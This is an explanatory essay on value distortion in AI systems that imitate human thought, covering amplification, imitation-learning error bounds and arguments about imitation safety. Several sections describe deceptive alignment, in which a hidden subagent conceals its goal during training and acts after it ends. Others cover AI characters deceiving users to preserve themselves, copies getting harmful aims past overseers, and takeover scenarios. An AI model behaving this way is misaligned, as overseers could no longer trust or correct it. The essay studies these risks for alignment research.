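# Value distortion in learned imitations of human cognition

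## What a learned imitation of human thought is, and what value distortion means

A learned imitation of human thought is a computer system that has learned from examples to reproduce what a person, or people in general, would say, choose or think. The examples may be written text, records of people's choices, or measurements of brain activity. The system's behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the system's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output resembles the human examples.

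Value distortion is a systematic difference between what the imitation's choices favour and what the imitated person's do. Suppose a hospital administrator decides every morning which ward gets the one spare nurse, and the hospital trains a copy of her on twenty years of her emails, memos and staffing decisions. The copy writes like her, reasons about budgets and infection control as she does, and almost always picks the ward she would have picked. But it gives slightly less weight than she does to patients who cannot complain, such as newborns, sedated patients and people with advanced dementia, perhaps because the letters in her files came from everyone else. A colleague reading the copy's memos would find nothing wrong, and the patients who lose out are the least able to report it.

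### Text, choices and brain recordings

The most widely used imitations learn from text. A large language model begins with next-word training, which developers call pre-training. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the word the author wrote more probable. After an enormous number of these steps, the result is a "base model", which can continue almost any text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of copying text, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable.

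Training a model to predict the next word produces something like an imitation of human thought. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explain why in *The Persona Selection Model*. One of their examples is a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm one. To continue a story like that plausibly, a model has to track what each character knows and wants. The same is true of continuing a forum argument or a speech by Barack Obama.

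Today's assistants are imitations of this kind, altered by further training. Developers give a base model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and reinforce the responses they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that the result is still mostly a character of the sort the base model learned from human writing, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Further training can also change more than developers intend. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests later expressed a desire to harm humans. The broad change did not appear when the requests openly asked for insecure code. Their explanation is that each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way. If they are right, a hospital that fine-tuned the administrator's copy to answer complaints more brusquely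 could change more than its tone.

Recorded choices are a more direct source than writing because they show what people did. The present-day example is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025). Centaur is a version of Llama, Meta's language model, fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts of these experiments describe each task in ordinary language and mark the keys the participant pressed. Training counted only the model's errors on those responses, so that it would learn to predict people's choices rather than the text of the instructions. Llama's own parameters stayed fixed, and training changed only a small added set, equal to 0.15% of them.

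Brain recordings are the third source. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) presents a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound. According to heise online's *Meta FAIR*, the model's training data covers more than 700 people and over 1,115 hours of functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow and oxygen levels in different regions of the brain. The model predicts brain activity rather than decisions, so a version fitted to the administrator might forecast how her brain responds to a film of a crowded ward, but we couldn't tell from that forecast alone where she would send the nurse.

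All three kinds of imitation match the original's outputs, but they can do so with very different internal workings. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs by running the same internal causal process as the original, at some chosen level of biological detail. Whole brain emulation would do this for a particular person's brain. They call a model a "simulation" if it matches the outputs but doesn't necessarily run the same process. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It reproduces the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. The diary contains far less information than would be needed to specify the writer's brain.

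Value distortion is possible because many different minds could have written the same diary. Some of them weigh things a little differently from the actual writer, and the training data isn't enough to tell them apart. Lifelike behaviour isn't enough either. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues wired a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but they call the result biologically meaningless.

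### Three things that look like value distortion

Random error is the easiest thing to confuse with value distortion, since both show up as disagreement with the original. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier test of digital twins, language models that are given data about one real person and answer as that person. The twins scored 72% for accuracy on questions held back from them, which was 88% of the score people got when they answered the same questions again. People therefore disagreed with themselves too, scoring only about 82% against their own earlier answers, and a copy that also scored 82% would be no worse than the person's second try.

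The two differ in whether the mistakes lean in one direction. Suppose one copy of the administrator picks the wrong ward on one morning in twenty, with no pattern to its mistakes. Over a year the mistakes roughly cancel and no ward is much worse off. A second copy is wrong just as often, but its mistakes all send the nurse somewhere else when she should have gone to the dementia ward. That ward loses about eighteen nurse-days a year. Both copies agree with the administrator 95% of the time, so they get the same score on a test that measures only the rate of agreement.

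Lack of skill is harder to distinguish from value distortion. A copy that misreads the infection figures and sends the nurse to the wrong ward still has the administrator's aims, and will choose as she would once it has the right figures. A copy with distorted values will keep choosing the wrong ward even with the right figures, and greater skill would only make it better at finding savings on the wards where nobody protests.

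A lack of skill can be hard to tell from value distortion when its errors consistently go in one direction. A copy that is poor at recognising pain in people who cannot speak would give them too little care year after year, even if it gave their pain full weight whenever it detected it. The staffing record alone would look the same in either case. We can test for the difference by telling the copy that a silent patient is in pain, and how badly, then checking whether it gives that patient as much care as a speaking patient in equal pain.

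If the administrator herself neglects patients who cannot complain, a copy that neglects them to the same degree has undistorted values, because they match hers. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) concedes that a naive replication of the brain's architecture would reproduce human weaknesses, such as favouritism towards family, party, gender and race, along with human strengths. It proposes copying selected properties instead, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. Applied to the administrator, that policy might produce a copy that treats silent patients better than she does. Most people would be glad of the difference, but the copy's values would still count as distorted because they differ systematically from hers. The definition takes the person as the standard, including choices she would be ashamed of, so it doesn't measure whether the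 copy's values are good.

### Why easy cases say little

When we say that the copy gives "slightly less weight" to some patients, we are describing how much relief for one group it will give up to obtain some amount of relief for another. Only a choice in which the two compete can reveal this exchange rate.

Suppose the spare nurse would prevent *a* hours of discomfort on a silent ward or *b* hours on a vocal one. The administrator counts every hour the same and sends the nurse to the silent ward whenever *a* is larger than *b*. The copy counts an hour on the silent ward as nine-tenths of an hour, so it sends the nurse there only when 0.9 × *a* is larger than *b*. If the nurse would prevent 10 hours on one ward and 4 on the other, both choose the ward with 10. They disagree only when *b* is between 0.9 × *a* and *a*, for instance when *a* is 10 and *b* is 9.5.

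If none of the mornings in a test falls in that narrow band, the copy will agree with her on all of them, however many there are. Much cruder distortions can also pass. A copy that counted the silent patients at half weight would still match her on any set of mornings where one ward's need was more than twice the other's. When patients aren't competing for a resource, even a copy that gives the silent patients very little weight will pass. For example, any copy that gives a sedated patient in pain some weight will agree that the patient should have a painkiller if the pharmacy has plenty. Asking the copy for its principles won't reliably reveal the distortion either, because it learned from her memos, and if she wrote that all patients count equally, it will write that too.

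The experiments behind Centaur include trade-offs that reveal people's attitudes to risk. In a simplified example from Binz and colleagues, a participant chooses between a sure 3 points and a lottery that gives 4 points with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. The lottery is worth 3.2 points on average, but the participant takes the sure 3, so certainty is worth at least 0.2 points to that person on that trial. If the sure option were 4 points, practically everybody would take it, and the choice would reveal nothing about their attitudes to risk. A single choice also sets only a lower limit on the value of certainty. To find how much certainty is worth to someone, an experimenter has to lower the sure amount step by step until the person switches to the lottery, and then repeat the series, because people waver near the switching point.

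Close trade-offs may be rare in the records an imitation learns from but common in the situations where it is later used. This is one form of distribution shift, a change from the kinds of situation seen in training to other kinds. The administrator's wards seldom compete on nearly equal terms in an ordinary year, but they do so every day in a bad influenza winter. A weight of 0.9 that had hardly ever affected a decision then affects many, even though the copy is the same. A shift can also do harm by putting the copy in situations unlike anything in the administrator's files. Training never fixed what weight the copy should give to anyone in those situations, so the weight it uses may be quite different.

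How well a model handles a shift depends on the model and the data. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) worked with recordings from the visual cortex of mice. They note that models fitted to natural videos predict responses to other natural videos well but responses to artificial patterns less well. The core of their own network also learned only from natural videos, but it used more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice. When fitted to new mice, the network predicted responses to flashing dots and noise patterns more accurately than networks that had learned from a single mouse. Broader data therefore helped with new stimuli, at least in predicting neural responses. For values, broader data help only if they contain the trade-offs in question.

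### Who wants imitations

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, want imitations of human thought because humans are the only general intelligence they have lived with. Mineault and colleagues call humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore the world safely and cooperate. Paul Christiano's proposal, amplification, would combine many copies of a weak but trusted agent into a more capable system, then train a new agent to imitate that system. Plans like these rely on trust in the original carrying over to the copies, which is justified only to the extent that the copies share the original's values.

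Social scientists have more immediate uses for these imitations. Peng and colleagues observe that simulated respondents do not tire, cost little, and can face dangerous or distressing scenarios without harm to anybody. Companies already sell this service, and one, simile.ai, recently raised $100 million. A pollster averaging across thousands of people can tolerate a good deal of random error, because most of it cancels out. But a bias that all the simulated respondents share stays in the average no matter how many the pollster adds.

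Finally, some people hope to preserve minds. The startup Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company's long-term goal is to simulate a human brain. *Un experimento revolucionario*, in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder, reports that Michael Andregg, a researcher linked to the company, spoke of eventually exploring whether human minds could be reproduced in digital systems. For this group, even a small change in values is a flaw in what they set out to save, even if the copy is useful to everyone else. Their hope is far ahead of the science. When demonstrations with a newly released map of the fly's nervous system spread online in September 2026, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded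 flies".

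## Does an inexact imitation keep the values of the person it copies?

In March 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a critique of amplification, Paul Christiano's plan to build capable AI systems out of copies of a trusted agent. Yudkowsky doubted that the plan could work, but he accepted what he considered its most interesting idea, that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly the same alignment properties as that human. He was fairly comfortable with giving Christiano enormous power and expecting it back later, and by this reasoning he could give it to an exact copy of Christiano too. He didn't extend this trust to a system trained by reinforcement learning to win Christiano's approval, because it might find ways to win approval that Christiano would reject if he understood them.

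An exact imitation gives every possible output the same probability as the person would, in every situation. If the hospital's copy of its administrator were exact, its values couldn't be distorted, because any difference in values would change the probability of some choice. No hospital could train such a copy from twenty years of files, and Yudkowsky argued that learning one would take an AI with far more than human ability. Any real copy will therefore be inexact. He wanted to know how quickly the guarantee against distortion weakens as the copy becomes less exact, and he thought the answer was far from obvious.

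### Copies of copies

The answer matters more for amplification than for a single copy, because amplification makes copies of copies. Suppose the hospital wants a five-year plan for every ward, which is too much for one copy of the administrator to work out in a day. It runs a hundred copies, gives each a piece of the problem and lets them message each other. Together they produce a better plan than any of them could alone. The hospital then trains a new model to imitate the whole group, makes a hundred copies of it, and repeats the process.

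Yudkowsky wrote D for the degree of imperfection that such a scheme allows, and called a copy within that limit a D-imitation. The group in the example consists of D-imitations of the administrator. The new model imperfectly imitates the group, so it is a DD-imitation. Nobody consults the administrator in the second round, so if the first copies give a silent patient's discomfort nine-tenths of its proper weight, the new model is trained to that standard. A second error of the same size in the same direction would reduce the weight to 0.81 of its proper value.

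Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a model for the process. In AlphaGo, a search through possible continuations improves on the network's first guess at a good move, and the network then learns to produce the improved moves directly. Yudkowsky answered that Go has an outside check because the rules determine who won, so a network that drifts towards bad moves loses games and the training corrects it. He asked readers to imagine a Go network whose only measure of improvement was its own evaluations. A hospital plan also has no final score. The only standard is the administrator's judgement, and after the first round the scheme has only imperfect copies of that judgement.

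Christiano replied that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, and that he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. This is reassuring about the person, but an inexact copy that thought for just as long might settle on a different answer.

Even copies with good values might form a group that does harm. Yudkowsky called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese letters by following written rules. The man can't make the replies kinder, because he doesn't know what they mean. Likewise, a hundred kind administrators who each handle a fragment of a plan could approve it, even if any of them would have refused after seeing the whole plan. The copies would also have to stay good in very strange working conditions, unlike anything in the files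 they learned from. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He made the narrower claim that misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures, so he would begin with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat.

### The X-and-only-X problem

Much of Yudkowsky's worry about inexact copies comes from the difficulty of checking what an AI produces. Suppose we ask an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Solving the cube is the property we want, X, and we can easily test it by running the program on many scrambled cubes and counting its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory in a pattern that makes the hardware send out mobile-phone signals. This hidden behaviour, Y, wouldn't lower the program's test score. We wanted a program optimised only for solving cubes, but no simple score can rule out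 other aims, because we can't list every possible Y in advance.

A team that cares only about X can score X and use reinforcement learning to train an agent on that score, while a careful team first has to solve new problems. Yudkowsky guessed that difficulties of this sort could together add two years to the careful team's work. Christiano described the cause a little differently. He said that reinforcement learning optimises the agent only for X but may produce an agent that itself pursues Y, and its actions then serve both.

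Exact imitation would avoid the problem because the copy's work would have the same properties as the original's. If an honest programmer would never hide a transmitter in a puzzle solver, an exact copy of her wouldn't either. An inexact copy gives no such guarantee, so we have to check its work. For the administrator, X might be a staffing plan that her colleagues accept as hers, and Y a bias against patients who can't complain. Unlike the transmitter, this bias could arise unintentionally from gaps in her files, but her colleagues would still approve the plan without noticing it.

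Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem, but he didn't think it plausible and his plan didn't rely on it. He hoped to solve the problem with two other lines of research. In informed oversight, a smarter agent checks a weaker one and has some insight into how the weaker one thinks, perhaps because the two share parameters. The overseer should then be able to tell when an action serves an undesirable end. In work on worst-case behaviour, researchers look for situations in which an agent is especially likely to do damage, or try to prove that it won't. Christiano called both problems hard, and said that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. He also expected to get the smarter overseer from amplification, so if an early round produced an overseer with slightly distorted values, it would judge later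 copies by those values.

### What each kind of inexactness guarantees

Yudkowsky's answer to his own question was that it depends on how the copy is inexact. Its outputs might be close to the person's when we treat both as lists of numbers and measure the distance between them. He expected this kind of closeness to lose the guarantee "pretty damn fast" if something clever chose where the differences fell. A care plan that prescribes 100 mg of a drug where the administrator would have approved 10 mg differs from hers by a single character. Random errors are less dangerous because most of them won't change a character that matters. But we can't tell from the distance alone whether the errors are random or all biased in the same direction. Mathematical bounds on error can give a maximum size for such a bias, but they don't remove it.

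Yudkowsky was much happier with a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano except that it is five IQ points less clever, provided we know for certain that the copy is inexact in no other way. A slightly less clever Christiano wouldn't hide transmitters in puzzle solvers. But nearly all of the reassurance comes from the condition, because meeting it amounts to already knowing that the values survived. Even then, the copy could cause harm, since a less clever administrator might miss signs of pain in sedated patients for years.

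Yudkowsky thought the defence failed if all we know is that the copy passes a Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a human. The test rules out only what the judge can detect, so the copy could still have any harmful Y that people wouldn't notice, and he thought many of these would be lethal. The test is even weaker as a check on values, because the copy only has to pass for some human. A copy with the priorities of the administrator's least sympathetic colleague would pass easily. The hospital could make the test stricter by asking people who know her to pick out her memos, but a copy that slightly undervalued silent patients could still write the same memos.

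Christiano accepted that his imitations would make many mistakes. He wanted a copy to be able to be much less clever than the original without pursuing different goals. In effect, he hoped that errors would make the copy duller but not harmful, and that oversight would catch any that did worse. Yudkowsky doubted that oversight would work. He thought an AI that could imitate people faithfully enough for amplification would be powerful enough to get things past its overseers, and he roughly estimated that exposing a rare bad prediction would take millions of comparisons with real people.

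### Do errors cost only competence?

Whether copying errors fall mainly on skill is partly an empirical question. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) compared models that learned from a teacher that ignored safety with models that learned from a teacher that carried out the same tasks safely. They measured how far each model's outputs were from its teacher's, both on tasks from its training and on new ones.

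In one experiment, small Llama language models learned to manage customer records in a simulated web browser. Their teacher was GPT-5.2, instructed with or without safety rules such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. In another, a neural network learned to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target. One safe teacher avoided forbidden regions, and another prepared for the worst that an outside force could do.

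| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Quadcopter | Prepares for outside forces | 0.71 | 194.16 |

The two settings use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a setting. With customer records, the students did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new ones the safe teacher's student fell much further behind its teacher than the other student did. With quadcopters, the students of safe teachers did somewhat worse than the other students even in training, and the gap was far larger on new targets.

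Slutzky and colleagues attribute the effect to how sharply the right behaviour changes with the task. They studied a simple control problem in which a matrix *Q* specifies the task and *K*(*Q*) is the best controller for it. The Lipschitz constant of *K* is the largest possible ratio between a change in the controller and the change in the task that caused it. When the constant is high, two similar tasks may need quite different controllers, so a student can't easily infer the controller for a new task from those it has seen. The researchers proved, under some technical conditions, that the constant for safe controllers is at least a certain multiple of the constant for unsafe ones. This multiple can be arbitrarily large, but in some cases it is below one, and the theorem then doesn't show that the safe constant is larger. In their simulations, the safe constant was always larger. Students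 that matched their teachers perfectly on every training task still had an average error of about 1,266 on new tasks if the teacher was safe, compared with 14 if it was unsafe.

These results make it harder to assume that careful conduct carries over to new tasks as readily as skill does. If the administrator's care for silent patients depends on the details of each case more than her budgeting does, her copy could still budget well in an influenza winter but lose some of the care. The results don't refute Christiano, however. The error measures distance from the teacher, so a student with a high error may have been clumsy rather than unsafe. The experiments also included none of the oversight he proposed, and following rules about email addresses is very different from having a person's values.

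### The case that imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that AI trained to imitate humans is unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitation that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one. An advanced imitation learner is likely to imitate well, because it is trained to be indistinguishable from people. So anyone who predicts disaster has to explain, with some rigour, how that training would fail.

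They go on to rebut six attempts at such an explanation. One comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), a short post by David Krueger. He considered a flexible model with a bias towards simple explanations, which learns to imitate human decisions by behavioural cloning (supervised learning to predict a demonstrator's next action). People make decisions partly by planning, so a good imitator should end up with something close to a human planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. For example, the person might plan only a certain distance ahead, while the AI infers a version of her planning with no such limit. If the AI imitated an administrator who plans to the end of the financial year, it could end up planning indefinitely and deny today's patients a nurse for the sake of savings decades away. Krueger feared that a planner with the wrong aims would seek power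 as a means to them. He also noted that the mistakes might be fairly harmless and that developers might choose models that can't learn to plan, and he described himself as significantly uncertain.

Cohen and Hutter read Krueger's worry as one about simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations might adopt the first, and the best possible way might begin with taking over the world. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its training data, and that a model on which people behave like people in most contexts, but like perfect optimisers in a few special ones, would be oddly complicated. Nothing in the data looks like perfect optimisation in this sense either. Even researchers who spend hours on the wording of a paper don't first seize the world's resources to get it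 right.

This seems to me a good answer to the fear of a takeover, because a takeover would clash with practically everything on record. It is weaker against Krueger's own example, because a copy that looks a little further ahead than the administrator will make the same choice as her on most mornings. Cohen and Hutter say that an advanced algorithm will probably make a small change to a model if the change would explain the data better. But the right planning horizon can explain the data better only if the data includes mornings when the two horizons lead to different wards.

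In the discussion under *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, one reader anticipated part of Cohen and Hutter's case, arguing that a second model that had learned to tell the imitator's actions from a human's would detect an attempt to seize the laboratory by force, because the person never does such things. The reader thought the second model would need access to the imitator's internal states to detect subtler plots. Krueger answered that he didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal judge in time and was concerned with the systems people might build in practice over the coming decades. Another reader pointed out that Christiano's latest plan now called for copying only a small part of human behaviour, in the hope of learning that part exactly, instead of imitating people broadly. That would make the first copy more trustworthy, but the same reader noted that Krueger's problem could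 return in later rounds, when new models imitate whole groups.

A more elaborate failure scenario is deceptive alignment, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, training happens to produce a "subagent", a part of the network with a goal of its own. The subagent predicts that training will alter it whenever the network's output differs from what a human would do. It therefore doesn't interfere with the human-like answers during training, which keeps its goal intact and makes the network look like an honest imitation until training ends and the subagent acts on its goal.

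Cohen and Hutter's first objection is that the subagent has no reason to hold these beliefs. It can do its job while treating the current computation as its entire world, and it has never seen its choices affect anything outside. Their second is that some other part of the network must be working out what a human would do, and during training the subagent only has to approve the result, which they remark a rock could do. Training would tend to replace the subagent with a fixed "yes" or put its parameters to better use. They admit that this second objection depends on how the network is built and isn't decisive, and they note that the examples in the original paper were about reinforcement learning, not imitation.

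If they are right, imitation training is unlikely to produce a schemer that plants the most frightening kinds of Y. But gaps in the administrator's files are enough to cause the hospital's problem, even without a schemer.

### What the safety argument leaves open

Cohen and Hutter claim only that imitation learners probably won't cause human extinction, and their argument works because a takeover would be conspicuous. The administrator's copy never takes over anything, so it is as safe as they say, but its values are still distorted. It fills in the staffing sheet each morning and takes orders from the hospital board, but a few times a month it sends the spare nurse to the wrong ward. Training corrects a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong, so smaller distortions get less correction, and a distorted weight that rarely changes a prediction gets little.

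Their first premise may also prove less than it seems to. Nobody has ever controlled all of humanity, but that could be because people don't want to or because others have always been able to stop anyone who tried. An imitation learns from records of how people behave when others can stop them. If it had far more power than any person, it would be in a situation those records don't cover, and its behavior would depend on how training had happened to make it generalize from them. I find the second premise, that few people would choose extinction, much more secure, but it still allows for an imitation that keeps everyone alive and governs them badly.

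The context decides which of many characters a language model plays, so it may also decide whose values the model acts on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes building AI without goals of its own, warns that some of these characters, if put in the AI's place, might deceive users to preserve themselves or gain more freedom. How to ensure that an AI trained to imitate humans behaves well in all contexts is an open problem, according to the paper. An oddly worded request from the hospital might therefore get an answer that reflects some other official's priorities, even if the copy usually reproduced the administrator's faithfully.

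Finally, Cohen and Hutter's argument covers systems that only imitate. They think agents trained to be as competent as possible over the long term are far more dangerous, and the leading language models are no longer pure imitations. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), these models are all reinforcement-learning agents that developers hold close to a purely predictive base model by penalizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The idea is that an agent with a slightly wrong reward can't do much harm if it has to stay close to an imitation of someone trustworthy.

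Cohen and colleagues find that this penalty isn't reliable when the base model is a Bayesian imitation, one that combines many hypotheses about the trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model has little evidence of what she would do, so it gives some probability to actions she would never take. An agent pursuing reward can choose one of those actions and still count as close to the imitation. Suppose the hospital then rewarded the administrator's copy for reducing complaints. The penalty would keep it near her usual decisions on ordinary mornings but constrain it least in an influenza winter, when the files contain the least evidence of what she would do.

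One proposed alternative replaces "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". It relies on an imitator that asks the person for help when it is uncertain. For example, a hospital's imitation of its administrator would ask the administrator about a decision it was unsure of instead of guessing. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the ideal version of this imitator.

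## How small errors grow or stay hidden: the mathematics

Training does little to correct a distorted priority that rarely affects choices, because the distortion barely changes the copy's average error.

### Rare cases barely move the average

Most developers train imitations by reducing log loss. Whenever the person makes a choice, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the imitation gave to that choice. A choice it rated at 99% costs 0.01, one it rated at 50% costs 0.69, and one it rated at 1% costs 4.6. The unit is the nat. Even an exact imitation has some loss, because people waver. KL divergence is the average extra loss of an inexact one. If P(x) is the probability that the person chooses option x, and Q(x) is the imitation's probability for it, then

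KL(P‖Q) = the sum over all options x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, explain the same quantity as expected evidence. Suppose the administrator made a choice, but we don't know whether she or her copy made it. The KL divergence is how much evidence we can expect the choice to give us that she made it. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds that she made it by about 2.7, and ten nats by about 22,000.

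Now suppose that one decision in 1,000 is a hard trade-off between wards A and B. The administrator picks A 99% of the time. Her copy matches her exactly on the other 999 decisions but picks A only 50% of the time on this one. The extra loss on the hard decision is

0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.5) ≈ 0.676 − 0.039 ≈ 0.637 nats.

Averaged over all 1,000 decisions, that is about 0.0006 nats each. A second copy might get the hard case right but, in everyday decisions, assign a probability of 89% to what she does 90% of the time. It would lose about 0.0005 nats per decision. The two losses are nearly the same, even though the first copy is missing a priority that she almost never abandons and the second copy's error hardly matters.

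The calculation assumes that hard decisions stay rare. If a bad influenza winter made half of all decisions hard, the first copy's average extra loss would be 0.32 nats, 500 times as high.

A large real network can still learn rare cases without doing worse on others, and a low enough average extra loss would prove that it had. For example, if the average is below 0.00001 nats, the extra loss on a case that comes up once in 1,000 decisions is at most 0.01 nats. But developers measure the total loss, which includes the person's own inconsistency. An administrator who follows a habit 90% of the time adds 0.33 nats per decision, and nobody knows that figure precisely enough to notice another 0.0006. For the same reason, it takes a great many samples to detect such a fault by comparing choices.

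### When one error leads to another

Each decision changes the situation for the next one, which the analysis so far has left out. If the copy leaves a ward short on Monday, it may face a backlog on Tuesday that the administrator would never have allowed and that appears nowhere in her files. Behavioural cloning trains the copy only on situations she faced, so one mistake makes another more likely.

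Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their bound. Let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total. Suppose the copy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters. Then

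J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the extra penalty can be up to 100² × 0.001, or 10 units. If each error added one unit and did not affect later steps, the extra penalty would be 100 × 0.001, or 0.1 units. The number of steps is squared because a longer run gives the copy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil.

The bound is a worst case, but total error does grow with the square of T in some problems. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. It errs at rate ε when given the correct previous item. In use it works from its own output, so one mistake can make every later item wrong until another mistake happens to correct it. With the same rate of 0.001 and 100 items, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if the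 model were always given the correct previous item.

Even if these first mistakes are entirely random, they can lead a copy into situations its files don't cover, where its values may differ from the administrator's.

An obvious remedy is to train the copy on its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The copy first learns from the expert's record. It then acts for a while, and the expert marks what she would have done in each situation the copy reached. The developers add these answers to the record, retrain the copy on everything collected so far, and repeat. The bound becomes

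J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy over all the situations collected, including those that earlier copies got into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If she can always recover at a cost of one unit, the main term in our example falls back to 0.1. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the main term can again grow with the square of T. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in the game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros. But it needs the expert to keep answering, and the later rounds of amplification don't involve her.

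Corrections aren't always necessary. The older analysis suggested that the number of demonstrations a copy needs to come within a given distance of the expert's performance grows with the square of the run's length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the number grows only in proportion to the length if the copy trains on log loss and three conditions hold: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the model can represent the expert's policy exactly, and the same parameters are used at every step.

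Their proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the copy and the expert first disagree, they face identical situations, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. Training with log loss keeps that chance small. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct, but it applies when we know only a copy's error rate per step.

People don't meet the first condition, because they sometimes contradict their own earlier answers. Foster and colleagues proved that, for experts who vary like this, the square remains in the worst case, even with corrections throughout. The square disappears again if no single action can change the eventual outcome by much. Sending a spare nurse to the wrong ward for one day probably meets that requirement on most days, but not when a patient's life depends on where the nurse goes.

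The second condition is no easier to meet, since no network can represent a particular human being exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) examines models that can't represent their source, and compares the trained model's error with that of the best model the network could have represented. For any training method that resembles next-token prediction, the ratio of these errors must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The training data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but such methods can't use it.

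In Foster and colleagues' experiments, copies of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player did no worse on longer runs, but copies that learned to close brackets in the right order did worse on longer strings. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of the expert's task. Every expert was a neural network and each copy had its expert's architecture, so the second condition held by design. The experiments therefore support the theory, but we can't infer from them how long an imitation of a person would keep behaving like that person. We also can't infer this from a test in which Centaur sees a participant's real earlier choices, because Centaur isn't continuing from its own.

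Errors may grow faster in imitations that control a body than in those that only write text. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look well behaved. With discrete words or choices, the growth is at most polynomial. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent the exponential growth, which is a reason to record the administrator on bad days as well as good ones.

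### One record fits many sets of values

Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour doesn't establish what they value, because people make mistakes. In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans gave the example of someone who promises to clean the house, then can't resist when a friend invites them to a party. The choice could reflect a bias, or the person could value living for the moment.

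Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this puzzle. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents her values by assigning a number to every action in every situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and contains all her rationality, biases and misjudgements. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any values, some planner produces that behaviour from those values. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the values and produce the observed behaviour anyway.

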